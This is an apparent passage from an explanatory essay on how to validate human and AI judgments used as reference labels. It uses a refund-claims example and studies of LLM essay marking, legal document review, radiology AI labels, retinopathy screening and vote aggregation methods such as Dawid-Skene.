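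*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 on marking 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best weighted kappa, whether from one model or a combination, was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three are below 0.70, and no model or prompt was best at all three universities. A vendor's agreement figure from one organisation may therefore be a poor guide to agreement at another.

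The models pulled marks towards the middle. Their combined marks were on average 11.6 points too high for assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those with first-class marks. Comparing averages can miss this because the errors partly cancel out. At Nottingham, Gemini's average was 0.8 points too low, about 0.11 standard deviations, which would satisfy the ETS criterion.

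Corsi and colleagues then tried to correct Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 points to every mark raised the weighted kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and reduced the average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. Stretching the marks instead, to match the spread of human marks, raised kappa to 0.491 but increased the average error to 7.58 points. A developer who tuned the system for kappa alone would have chosen the version with the larger average error.

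The three models also differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63.4 per cent of assignments, compared with the 18.8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. An unusually high or low human mark would also put all three on the same side, which inflates the figure, but the models' errors remained strongly correlated after Corsi and colleagues controlled for the human mark. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where their agreement with human markers was lowest. So if three models agree on a refund, the firm can't count them as three independent opinions.

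The human benchmark in this study is weak because each assignment had only one final human mark. Corsi and colleagues had to take correlations between markers from earlier British studies, and these ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Almost any moderately good system would fall in that range. The refund firm can get a better benchmark by having a second clerk decide a random sample of its own claims without seeing the first clerk's decisions.

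#### Legal document review

In American lawsuits and some government investigations, a party must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers call these documents "responsive". Roitblat and colleagues studied a review from Verizon's takeover of the telecoms company MCI. The review took 225 attorneys about four months, covered 1.6 million items and cost $13.6 million.

About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two commercial systems classified all 1.8 million usable documents. The table gives the published agreement figures and kappas calculated from the published counts. The last row is for an imaginary program that calls every document in the sample non-responsive.

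| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team A and original review | 75.6% | 0.16 |
| Team B and original review | 72.0% | 0.15 |
| Team A and Team B | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| System C and original review | 83.2% | 0.25 |
| System D and original review | 83.6% | 0.29 |
| "Never responsive" and original review | 90.2% | 0.00 |

Both systems agreed with the original review more often than either team did, but a program that handed over no documents would have agreed with it even more often. The systems found 46 and 53 per cent of the documents that the original attorneys had called responsive, while the teams found 49 and 54 per cent. The systems agreed more often overall because they flagged fewer of the documents that the attorneys had rejected. The teams may have taken a broader view of what the government had asked for.

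Roitblat and colleagues argue that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. If ordinary human review is reasonable, so is a system that matches it. The human–human benchmark suits this argument, which concerns whether the system can stand in for accepted practice. But their abstract calls machine categorisation "no less accurate" than a team of reviewers, although they also write that they can't claim to know which documents were truly relevant. One system had also relied partly on the two teams' answers, after Oot, a co-author and senior Verizon litigator, settled their disagreements.

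*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) compares language models with both older methods. Conventus Law describes a comparison between aiR for Review, Relativity's generative tool, and active learning, in which a program learns from lawyers' decisions as they review documents. Of the documents aiR flagged, 29 per cent were responsive, compared with 39 per cent for active learning, but aiR missed fewer important documents. Which is better depends on whether missing a document is worse than reading an unnecessary one, and an agreement rate gives both errors equal weight.

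Courts may not require much evidence about such errors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the US court in *Schulte* described aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review", the category for earlier machine-learning tools that courts have accepted for over a decade. DLA Piper reads the case to mean that a party doesn't have to disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency in the documents that party handed over.

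### When the answer is written in prose

Kappa can be calculated only after someone decides which answers match. For free text, that decision can change the result. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* points out that the Redgrave study of generative document review tested only yes/no labels, although the same software also writes summaries and chronologies. No answer key exists for a chronology. Checking its citations isn't enough, because a citation can lead to the right document even when the text misrepresents what the document means.

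Suppose a clerk writes, "We will refund £40 today," and the AI drafts, "We will refund £40 once we receive the kettle." The amount is the same, but the AI has added a condition. A rubric, a written list of the points to compare, can settle whether that matters. The firm might list the decision, the amount, any conditions and the reason given, then ask a judge whether the two messages match on each. Here they would match on the first two points but not on the third. The firm should write the rubric before it sees the results and report each point separately, because otherwise it could raise the agreement rate by dropping conditions from the list.

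Sometimes the AI and the clerk differ and neither is wrong. The AI may mention a correct fact that the clerk left out, or the firm may be equally happy with a refund and a replacement, so the rubric needs to allow for several acceptable answers. A draft could also match the clerk's message on every listed point and still promise a delivery date that the firm can't meet, so the rubric should have a separate entry for false statements.

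People can apply the rubric, but firms often want another language model to do it because it can compare thousands of answers cheaply. Research on scoring short school answers, which also requires deciding whether free text satisfies a rubric, gives some reason for caution. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies of models scoring children's answers to ten questions. Even the best models fell short of human-level agreement. How hard people found a question to score had no observed effect on how well models scored it, and models did worst on some of the questions that people found easiest to score. A firm therefore can't assume that a model will judge a comparison correctly because its clerks find it obvious.

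More detailed instructions may not help. In the study of university marking, giving the models the full rubric improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. The combined machine marks correlated with 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and length, while human marks correlated with only five. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges favoured answers because of their length or order. The firm can test for an order effect by swapping the two messages and checking whether the verdict changes.

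A judge's errors also make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose a model judge recognises 95 per cent of true matches but also accepts 20 per cent of mismatches. An AI whose drafts truly match the clerks' 60 per cent of the time would score 65 per cent, and one whose drafts match 90 per cent of the time would score 87.5 per cent, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. To estimate the judge's two error rates, people need to check a random sample of its verdicts, including pairs it called the same. If the firm checks only the pairs the judge called mismatches, it will never find the drafts that the judge wrongly accepted. Switching to another company's model as judge may not help, since the three models that marked the university assignments came from different companies and still shared many of their errors.

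## What makes a human judgment validated

A validated judgment has passed a stated check, but the refund firm still has to decide which check to use. It could rely on a senior clerk, take a vote, see whether a clerk gives the same answer twice, compare the decision with the written policy, inspect the kettle, or wait to see whether the customer appeals. These checks can give different answers for the same claim, so the firm should choose before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever check makes the AI or its own staff look good.

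### The judge's credentials

An expert's qualifications and years of service are the easiest things to check, because they are on file before the first claim arrives. They help to exclude people who have never learned the task. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) note in *Expert Status and Performance* that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do.

Credentials are less useful for choosing among people who already work in the field. Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops for 123 people in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then rated how well they and the others would do on questions with known answers. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (correlation 0.85), but those ratings did not significantly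 predict accuracy in any workshop.

This is evidence of a weak link rather than no link. In four of the six workshops, the more highly rated people were somewhat closer to the truth on their first answers. Each workshop had 13 to 25 people answering five to ten questions, so a modest relationship would be hard to detect. Some credentials may also be more informative than others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people and found that titles, employers and age made no clear difference to performance. But people who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated, meaning that their stated certainty better matched how often they were right.

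Testing reviewers reveals more about their judgment than reading their CVs. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, draw on 49 studies that measured experts' performance, and argue against attributing the differences between experts to chance alone. The refund firm could test its reviewers in a similar way by adding old claims with well-established answers to each reviewer's queue.

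Even courts often lack evidence of an expert's tested ability. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined 11 experts in an Australian case and found such information for only three. One of the three, a specialist in bloodstain patterns, classified stains in the witness box and then conceded that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

### When experience produces skill

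Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

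Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although the nurses could not at first explain how. Sick infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen enough cases to learn them. A stock trader may have just as much experience but has little to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

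An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein also expect most professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud.

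The firm should therefore ask what each clerk has had a chance to learn. If the warehouse reports back on returned goods, a clerk may learn to recognise damage that happened in transit. But if nobody tells clerks which customers lied, they may learn very little about judging honesty, even after ten years. The firm could reasonably accept a clerk's judgment about transit damage and require another check on a customer's honesty.

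### Labels that looked authoritative at an American hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed a large American radiology department for 11 months in 2019 as it evaluated five AI tools. They call the hospital Urbanside. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed the managers, who were radiologists or medically trained AI specialists.

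The managers first looked at each tool's reported accuracy, then at who had supplied the labels. The labellers often had impressive credentials, such as the four radiologists with between four and 28 years of experience who had labelled the chest X-rays. Satisfied with the claims, the managers ran their own pilots and chose Urbanside experts to supply new reference labels.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Urbanside's labels |
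|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | One of four experts, then revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Mammograms | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Laboratory results or diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |
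| Urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior radiologists |

All five tools disappointed the managers. When they projected the brain tool's output on a screen, they saw it had included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. To find out why, they began comparing the information the tools used with the information their own experts used. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, while a radiologist would also consider the patient's history. In the mammogram study, the readers had not looked at earlier images, to keep the comparison with the AI even. Radiologists would regard that omission as malpractice in ordinary practice.

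Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". Know-what is the answer an expert records, such as "malignant". Know-how is what the expert does to become sure enough to record it, including comparing images, ordering another test and asking a colleague. The labels contained only the answers, and even highly qualified experts could have produced them in a way they would never accept with a patient.

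The managers then came to doubt their own labels too. One admitted that she had no idea how good she and her colleagues were at judging bone age. Radiologists use different atlases for that task, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. A manager said of the mammogram pilot that the model had often been wrong and so had the radiologist.

For both breast tools, Urbanside replaced biopsies and long follow-up with one radiologist's opinion in most cases, so its pilot used weaker labels than the developers had. This weakens the paper's evidence that the tools performed poorly, because some of the disagreements may have been the radiologist's errors. The paper also lists biopsies as the source of the mammogram tool's original labels, so the complaint about earlier images may be about the human readers the tool was compared with. The paper describes the managers' reactions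 in detail but gives no accuracy figures for the pilots.

Three tools still moved forward. The managers thought the chest tool's errors were tolerable because it only changed the order in which radiologists read scans. They also thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve it. The two breast tools had no such advantage, and their future was unclear. The managers could decide what to try next without good labels because doctors would still make the diagnosis, a safeguard they would lose if the AI diagnosed alone.

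### Agreement among peers

If several people judge a case separately and give the same answer, that answer is unlikely to be one person's random slip. Agreement works well as a check when everyone is aiming at the same target and has some skill. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) describes an experiment where 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. The researchers ranked the golfers by how close their shots were to the group's average distance, and then by how close they were to the target. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, so the group's average was a good substitute for the correct answer.

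Experts who agree with each other can still share a mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe baseball scouts who had plenty of chances to learn their trade but often ignored important facts about players and gave too much weight to how the players looked. A panel of such scouts could agree on a player because they all overvalued his athletic appearance.

Often there is no consensus among experts. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a "noise audit" at an insurance company, which measured unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. Several employees separately judged the same cases. The median difference among underwriters, who set the price of a policy, was 55 per cent, and among claims adjusters, who set the payout, it was 43 per cent, as strategy+business reports in *How noisy is your company?*. In a separate survey, 828 senior executives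 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the variation they expected in expert judgments.

The audit measures the difference between two figures by dividing the gap by their average. For example, if one adjuster would pay £785 and another £1,215, the gap is £430 and the average is £1,000, so the difference is 43 per cent. If the company records the first adjuster's figure as the reference label, an AI that proposes £1,215 will be marked £430 too high, although it would have been marked correct if the second adjuster had handled the case.

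A noise audit is attractive because it needs no correct answers, only a set of cases and people willing to judge them twice. Without correct answers, however, it can't show which adjuster is closer to the truth. Averaging the judgments of 12 underwriters would remove the noise but, as with essay raters, leave any shared bias, according to an interview with Kahneman quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019).

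### Consistency on repeated cases

People also judge the same case differently at different times. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments and compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate. Each model applied the clinician's habits the same way every time, so inconsistency must have made the clinicians less accurate.

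A judge who gives a different answer to the same file next month can't be right both times, which makes consistency a reasonable minimum requirement. By itself, though, it is too easy to meet. A clerk who offers everyone £20 is perfectly consistent. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, therefore combined it with discrimination, the tendency to respond differently to different cases. Their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index is

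CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical answers, discrimination is usually the variance between cases (the "mean square between" in an analysis of variance), and inconsistency is the variance between repeated answers to the same case. A higher score is better. Suppose a clerk sets payments for three damaged items, then sees the same files again a month later.

| Item | First payment | Second payment | Average |
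|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kettle | £10 | £12 | £11 |
| Toaster | £20 | £22 | £21 |
| Lamp | £30 | £32 | £31 |

The average of all six payments is £21. The three item averages differ from it by −10, 0 and 10, so discrimination is 2 × (100 + 0 + 100) / 2 = 200. The multiplier is 2 because the clerk judged each item twice, and the divisor is one less than the number of items. Each payment is £1 away from the average for its item, so the six squared differences add up to 6. Dividing 6 by the three items gives an inconsistency of 2, so the index is 200 / 2 = 100.

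Suppose the customers were actually owed £31 for the kettle, £21 for the toaster and £11 for the lamp. The clerk has the order backwards and still scores 100, because the formula doesn't include the correct payments. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, without any link to performance. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledge that a skilled judge should score well, but a high score doesn't prove skill.

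The index has had mixed results. *Criteria for performance evaluation* tested it on tasks with known answers. Its ranking of the golfers had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy, and the correlation for 20 students doing mental arithmetic was 0.46. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly and had no relationship with flight experience. The refund firm could use the index to find clerks whose judgments are too erratic to serve as labels, but it would need another check for the remaining clerks.

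### Conformity to a written rule

A written rule allows a reviewer to check a decision without trusting the person who made it. If the refund policy sets a deadline of 30 days after delivery, anyone can check the dates to see whether the clerk applied it. Rules also keep a customer's outcome from depending on which clerk opens their email. And some questions, such as how long the refund deadline should be, have a correct answer only because a rule sets one.

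For other questions, the rule is only someone's attempt to describe the right answer. A neuroradiologist at Urbanside followed the department's standard protocol and still produced a poor brain tumour label. When the managers examined it, they found patchy areas in the middle of the tumour. One manager observed that the label was acceptable under the protocol, but that the protocol might not be a good standard.

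A rule can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For the chest X-ray pilot, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal", which changed how many scans the tool would move to the front of the queue. This was a sensible decision about priorities, but it would also have changed the tool's score even though the tool and the patients were the same. The copy of the rule kept with each record would reveal such a change.

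### Better evidence than the original decision-maker had

The term "ground truth" was in use in remote sensing by the 1960s. According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, one definition in that field is information from direct measurement on the ground, as opposed to interpretation of data collected from a distance. Someone who walked to a field and looked at the crop would provide ground truth under this definition, while a second person looking at the same satellite image would not.

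*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) followed the same principle in testing IDx-DR, an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The system was meant to give a result without a doctor reading the images, so agreement with an ordinary clinic doctor would have been a weak test.

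The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff took two photographs of each eye for the AI. Trained photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans that show the retina in cross-section. These went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which specialises in grading such images. Its readers graded them on an established severity scale without seeing the AI's answers, and their grades became the reference labels.

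The investigators had set thresholds of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity for more than mild disease in advance. Among the 819 people with complete results, the AI reached 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true sensitivity could have been a little below 85 per cent. The 81 people without complete results are also a concern, because an eye that is difficult to photograph may be difficult to diagnose.

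These labels combined several of the checks. The readers had relevant training and followed a written scale, but their answers were better than a second opinion because of the additional images. The labels are still estimates of the retina's condition on one day, and they don't show which patients later lost their sight.

Better evidence can show the correct outcome without showing whether the original judgment was sound. If the warehouse finds a crack that was not visible in the photograph, the firm learns what it owed the customer, but not whether the clerk or the AI judged the photograph well. To assess that, the firm needs a second label from a reviewer who saw only the file.

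The usual obstacle to getting better evidence for labels is cost. For breast cancer, the profession's standard is a laboratory result or long-term records, and the Urbanside managers knew this when they settled for one radiologist's opinion. A cheaper approach is to get the better evidence for a random sample of cases and use it to estimate how often the ordinary labels are wrong.

### The later outcome

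If a decision aims to predict something that will happen anyway, the event itself is the best label because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or agreement. Weather forecasters, for example, learn within days whether it rained, and Burgman and colleagues cite forecasting as a field in which judgment improves with experience.

Outcomes are a less reliable test of judgment when the decision affects them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting people. A hospital that scored a doctor like him by outcomes would rate him highly and might train an AI on his predictions.

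Some outcomes are also ambiguous. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that if a patient never returns, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or gotten worse and gone elsewhere. The refund firm has the same problem when an unhappy customer doesn't appeal.

### A claims handler who rightly breaks the rule

Suppose the refund policy requires clerks to refuse any claim made more than 30 days after delivery. A customer reports a broken kettle 41 days after the recorded delivery date. An experienced handler pays anyway, because she has noticed that one carrier records a parcel as delivered when it reaches a collection shop. A stamp in the customer's photograph shows that this parcel was collected on day 35.

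Her credentials support the decision, but they would support it equally if she had paid as a favour to a friend. Four of five colleagues who read the file apply the deadline and refuse, so a vote would count her as wrong. A strict comparison with the policy would too. If she has also paid other customers whose parcels waited at a shop, she is at least consistent. The outcome doesn't show whether she was right, because customers rarely complain about being paid, even when they didn't deserve it.

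The carrier's collection record is more useful. It can confirm that the customer had the parcel for only six days before writing, but not that "delivery" in the policy means collection. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide that, preferably without knowing which answer was the handler's and which was the AI's. If they agree with the handler, the label should be "pay", with the reason beside it. The firm should then correct the policy and recheck earlier claims involving the same carrier, since some of their labels are probably wrong too.

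The AI's refusal now counts as an error, but the log should show what kind of error it was. If the AI had the photograph and missed the stamp, it may need better training. If the handler learned about the collection shop by telephone, the AI lacked the information it needed, and the firm needs to give it access to the carrier's records or route such claims to a person.

Experience alone doesn't justify trusting people whenever they break a rule. Kahneman and Klein describe Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies comparing human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, even though the humans had more information. Meehl's result doesn't apply directly to a refund policy written by a manager, which isn't a statistical model, but it is a good reason to review a random sample of departures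 from the rule, including the ones nobody remembers. Kahneman and Klein also regard recognising an unusual case as a mark of expertise. The sample would show whether this handler has that skill or simply makes many exceptions.

### Who may validate

All these checks can fail if the person applying them wants a particular answer. A reviewer employed by the AI's vendor has a reason to find the AI right, and a clerk who expects the AI to take over the job has a reason to find it wrong. This can happen even when both are honest, because the claims that need review are often ones a reasonable person could decide either way.

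This effect can reverse the result. In the refund log, the AI and the clerks disagreed on 100 of 1,000 claims. We assume for simplicity that both were right on the other 900. If the vendor's reviewer sides with the AI on 70 of the disagreements, the AI scores 97 per cent and the clerks 93 per cent. If a worried clerk reviews them instead and sides with the AI on only 40, the AI scores 94 per cent and the clerks 96 per cent.

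Conflicts of interest are common inside organisations too. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes an institute at Duke University that builds tools for the university's hospitals. Its project managers and project leaders are accountable for developing, deploying and evaluating the tools, and its funding has incubated 12 companies. The people who judge a tool have often spent a year trying to make it succeed, though this doesn't show that the institute's evaluations are biased. At Urbanside, some managers led AI projects while also working as radiologists, so they had reasons to judge the AI both favourably and unfavourably.

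Staff resistance can contain useful information, however. Emergency doctors at Duke largely ignored a tool meant to identify heart attack patients who didn't need intensive care. It failed because it made them type in data by hand and mainly benefited another department. The doctors said they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job", and an evaluator who dismissed their views as wounded pride or self-interest would have missed these reasons.

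Employees' fears are sometimes justified. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research on a sales department whose staff kept working in their own way and used a new predictive tool only for show. Their use still produced data that trained the model and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales staff. People asked to label cases for an AI might reasonably want to know how the organisation plans to use the results.

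Most people who understand refund claims work in refunds or sell software for them, so the firm can't find reviewers with no interests, but it can limit what those interests affect. If reviewers don't know which answer came from the AI, they can't deliberately favour it. The vendor shouldn't choose the cases or write the rule for judging them, because either can bias the results even when the reviewer is fair. The firm can also give the same sample to a vendor's reviewer and a clerk, and compare how often each agrees with the AI. If their answers differ as much as in the example, the firm needs someone else to settle the claims before it uses the labels.

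IDx paid for the trial of its own product, and Abràmoff, the lead author, had founded the company. But an outside reading centre produced the trial's labels without seeing the AI's output, which made them more credible. A buyer can ask any vendor for the same details. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, advise treating a vendor's reluctance to discuss the source of its labels as a serious warning sign.

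## Combining judgments when experts disagree

Even well-chosen reviewers sometimes disagree about a claim, so the refund firm needs a way to turn their answers into one label. It can count votes, let a senior person decide, have the reviewers talk until they agree, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable reviewers. All four methods assume that the claim has one correct answer, which isn't always true.

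### Counting votes

Suppose three clerks judge each claim separately, each is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three clerks are right or when exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

The vote therefore cuts the errors from 15 in every 100 claims to about six.

Now suppose that 7.5 per cent of claims contain something that fools all three clerks, such as a doctored photograph. If each clerk is still right 85 per cent of the time overall, each must be right on 0.85 / 0.925, or 91.9 per cent, of the other claims. The majority is then right on 98.1 per cent of those, which is only 91 per cent of all claims. Five clerks with unrelated errors would reach 97 per cent, but if the same 7.5 per cent of claims fool every clerk, no number of clerks can get much past 92.5 per cent.

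The firm can't detect the shared mistake by looking at the votes, because the mistake makes the clerks agree more often and so look more reliable. If their errors are unrelated, the three clerks are unanimous on 62 per cent of claims, and about one unanimous answer in 180 is wrong. With the shared mistake, they are unanimous on 79 per cent, and nearly one in ten of those answers is wrong.

### Ruling by a senior expert

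The firm could instead have two clerks judge each claim and send it to a senior colleague only if they disagree. Two clerks who are each right 85 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, disagree on 25.5 per cent of claims. If the senior colleague is also right 85 per cent of the time, the labels are as accurate as those from a three-way vote, but the firm pays for a third opinion on only about a quarter of the claims. If the senior colleague is right on 95 per cent of the disputed claims, 96.5 per cent of the labels are right.

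That figure may be optimistic, because disputed claims are often the hardest. The senior colleague also never sees the claims on which both clerks make the same mistake. One person's habits become the standard for every disputed claim, so if the senior colleague is too suspicious of blurred photographs, the labels will reflect that bias. The firm should at least hide the clerks' names, so that the ruling doesn't depend on who is more experienced.

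### Discussion, and what it changed in an eye-disease study

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared voting with discussion as ways to grade retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists first graded the photographs separately on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative). They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed on one grade.

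The panel's final grade differed from the majority's on 113 of the 1,813 usable photographs, and was more severe on 97 of those. The panel graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have missed 25 of these (11.9 per cent) by grading them mild or healthy, and the individual specialists had missed between 18 and 26 per cent.

A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the majority of three other ophthalmologists differed from the panel. In 69 of them, the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 involved artefacts, such as a dust spot on the lens that looked like disease. If only one of three graders notices a microaneurysm, the other two outvote them, but in a discussion that grader can point it out.

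The choice of labels also changed how good the AI appeared to be. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of a model on how well they detected moderate or worse disease.

| Version of the model | AUC with majority labels | AUC with adjudicated labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two earlier versions of the model scored higher against the majority labels than against the adjudicated labels, while the final version scored the same against both. The choice of labels also changed how much of the improvement appeared to come from sharper images. They accounted for 0.026 of the total gain of 0.034 with majority labels, but only 0.018 of 0.044 with adjudicated labels. The pattern reversed for detecting mild or worse disease, where sharper images barely helped when measured against the majority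 labels but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated ones. Developers relying on majority labels to decide what to work on next could therefore have overestimated or underestimated the value of sharper images, depending on the task.

The adjudicated labels are probably better, but the study can't show by how much. The same three specialists produced both sets of labels, and no further test confirmed their final grades. During the discussions, they also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, so some changes reflect a new definition rather than a corrected mistake. The 11.9 per cent is therefore the share of cases that the vote missed when judged against the panel's later opinion.

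Discussion also takes a lot of experts' time. Krause and colleagues used it to grade a separate set of 3,737 photographs for adjusting the model, a set about 0.22 per cent the size of the training set. They credit those grades with much of the model's improvement, but they also gave it more training data, sharper images and a new design, so it is unclear how much the better labels helped on their own.

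If the refund firm has its clerks discuss a case, it should store each clerk's answer first. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the clerks changed their minds because of the evidence or because one colleague wouldn't give way.

### Weighting reviewers without an answer key

Voting gives careless and careful clerks equal weight. The firm could give careful clerks more, but without correct answers it doesn't know who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for medical records on which observers differ. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and the observers' errors.

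1. Guess the label for each claim, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each clerk's error rates, such as how often clerk B says "pay" when the label is "refuse".
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each claim, giving more weight to clerks who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

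Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a page of software documentation, sets out the same two alternating estimates. For each claim, step 3 calculates

P(c) ∝ p(c) × e₁(k₁, c) × e₂(k₂, c) × e₃(k₃, c)

Here c is a possible true answer, p(c) is the share of claims for which c is true, and e₁(k₁, c) is the probability that clerk 1 gives the answer k₁ when c is true. The symbol ∝ means that the results for "pay" and "refuse" must still be scaled to add up to 1.

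Suppose three clerks judge 1,000 claims. For simplicity, assume that half the claims deserve payment and that each clerk is equally accurate on those that do and those that don't.

| How the clerks answered | Claims |
|---|---:|
| All three agree | 628 |
| Only A differs | 52 |
| Only B differs | 160 |
| Only C differs | 160 |

If the majority is always right, A is right on 94.8 per cent of claims, and B and C on 84 per cent each. With these error rates, when A differs from the other two, the majority has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The next round of estimates lowers that chance to 51 per cent, and the one after to 46 per cent, which makes A's answer more likely to be right. The chance eventually settles at about 25 per cent, with A's estimated accuracy at 98 per cent and that of B and C at 80 per cent. The labels then follow A on all 52 claims where A disagrees with both B and C.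 If the assumptions hold, 98 per cent of the labels are right, compared with 95.4 per cent for the majority vote.

The method works because clerk A agrees with clerk B on 788 claims and with clerk C on 788, while B and C agree with each other on only 680. If the clerks' errors are unrelated, the one who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. But if B and C had learned the same mistake from one trainer, they would agree more often, and the method would overrate them. The basic method also treats all claims as equally hard, although a difficult claim can lead several clerks to the same mistake even if they have had no contact.

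### Entering the AI as one more rater

Counting the AI's existing answer to each claim as an extra rating would make the label depend partly on the answer it is meant to check. Suppose the label is the majority answer of two clerks and the AI. Whenever the clerks differ, the AI's answer decides the label, so the two always match. The clerks in the earlier example differ on 25.5 per cent of claims. A program that answered at random would match the label on all of those claims and on half of the rest, so it would score 63 per cent instead of 50.

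Statistical weighting can make this worse when raters share their training. Suppose a clerk is right on 90 per cent of claims, while two AI models are each right on 80 per cent. The models learned from the same data and always give the same answer. The clerk agrees with them on 74 per cent of claims (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The simplified Dawid–Skene method used above would estimate the models' accuracy at 100 per cent and the clerk's at 74 per cent, even though the clerk is the most accurate of the three.

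Real models don't agree this perfectly, but the three that marked the British university assignments shared many errors. A model trained on the clerks' past decisions can also repeat the clerks' errors. The firm should keep the AI's answers out of any label it uses to score that AI, and be cautious about using a similar model as a substitute rater.

### Why the experts disagreed

Before choosing a method, the firm should find out why its clerks disagreed. One possible cause is a slip, such as misreading a delivery date. Clerks rarely make the same slip on the same case, so voting works well against slips, as does asking the clerk to look again.

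Experts may also disagree because some of them lack information, as when only one handler knew about the carrier's collection shops. Voting works poorly in such cases because the only informed person may be outvoted. The firm should show everyone the missing information and ask again.

Sometimes, though, a question has more than one defensible answer. Suppose the policy is to refund goods that "arrive damaged", and a working kettle arrives with a scratch on its base. Two careful clerks with the same file could disagree, and more evidence about the kettle wouldn't settle it, because the policy has no rule on whether a hidden scratch counts as damage.

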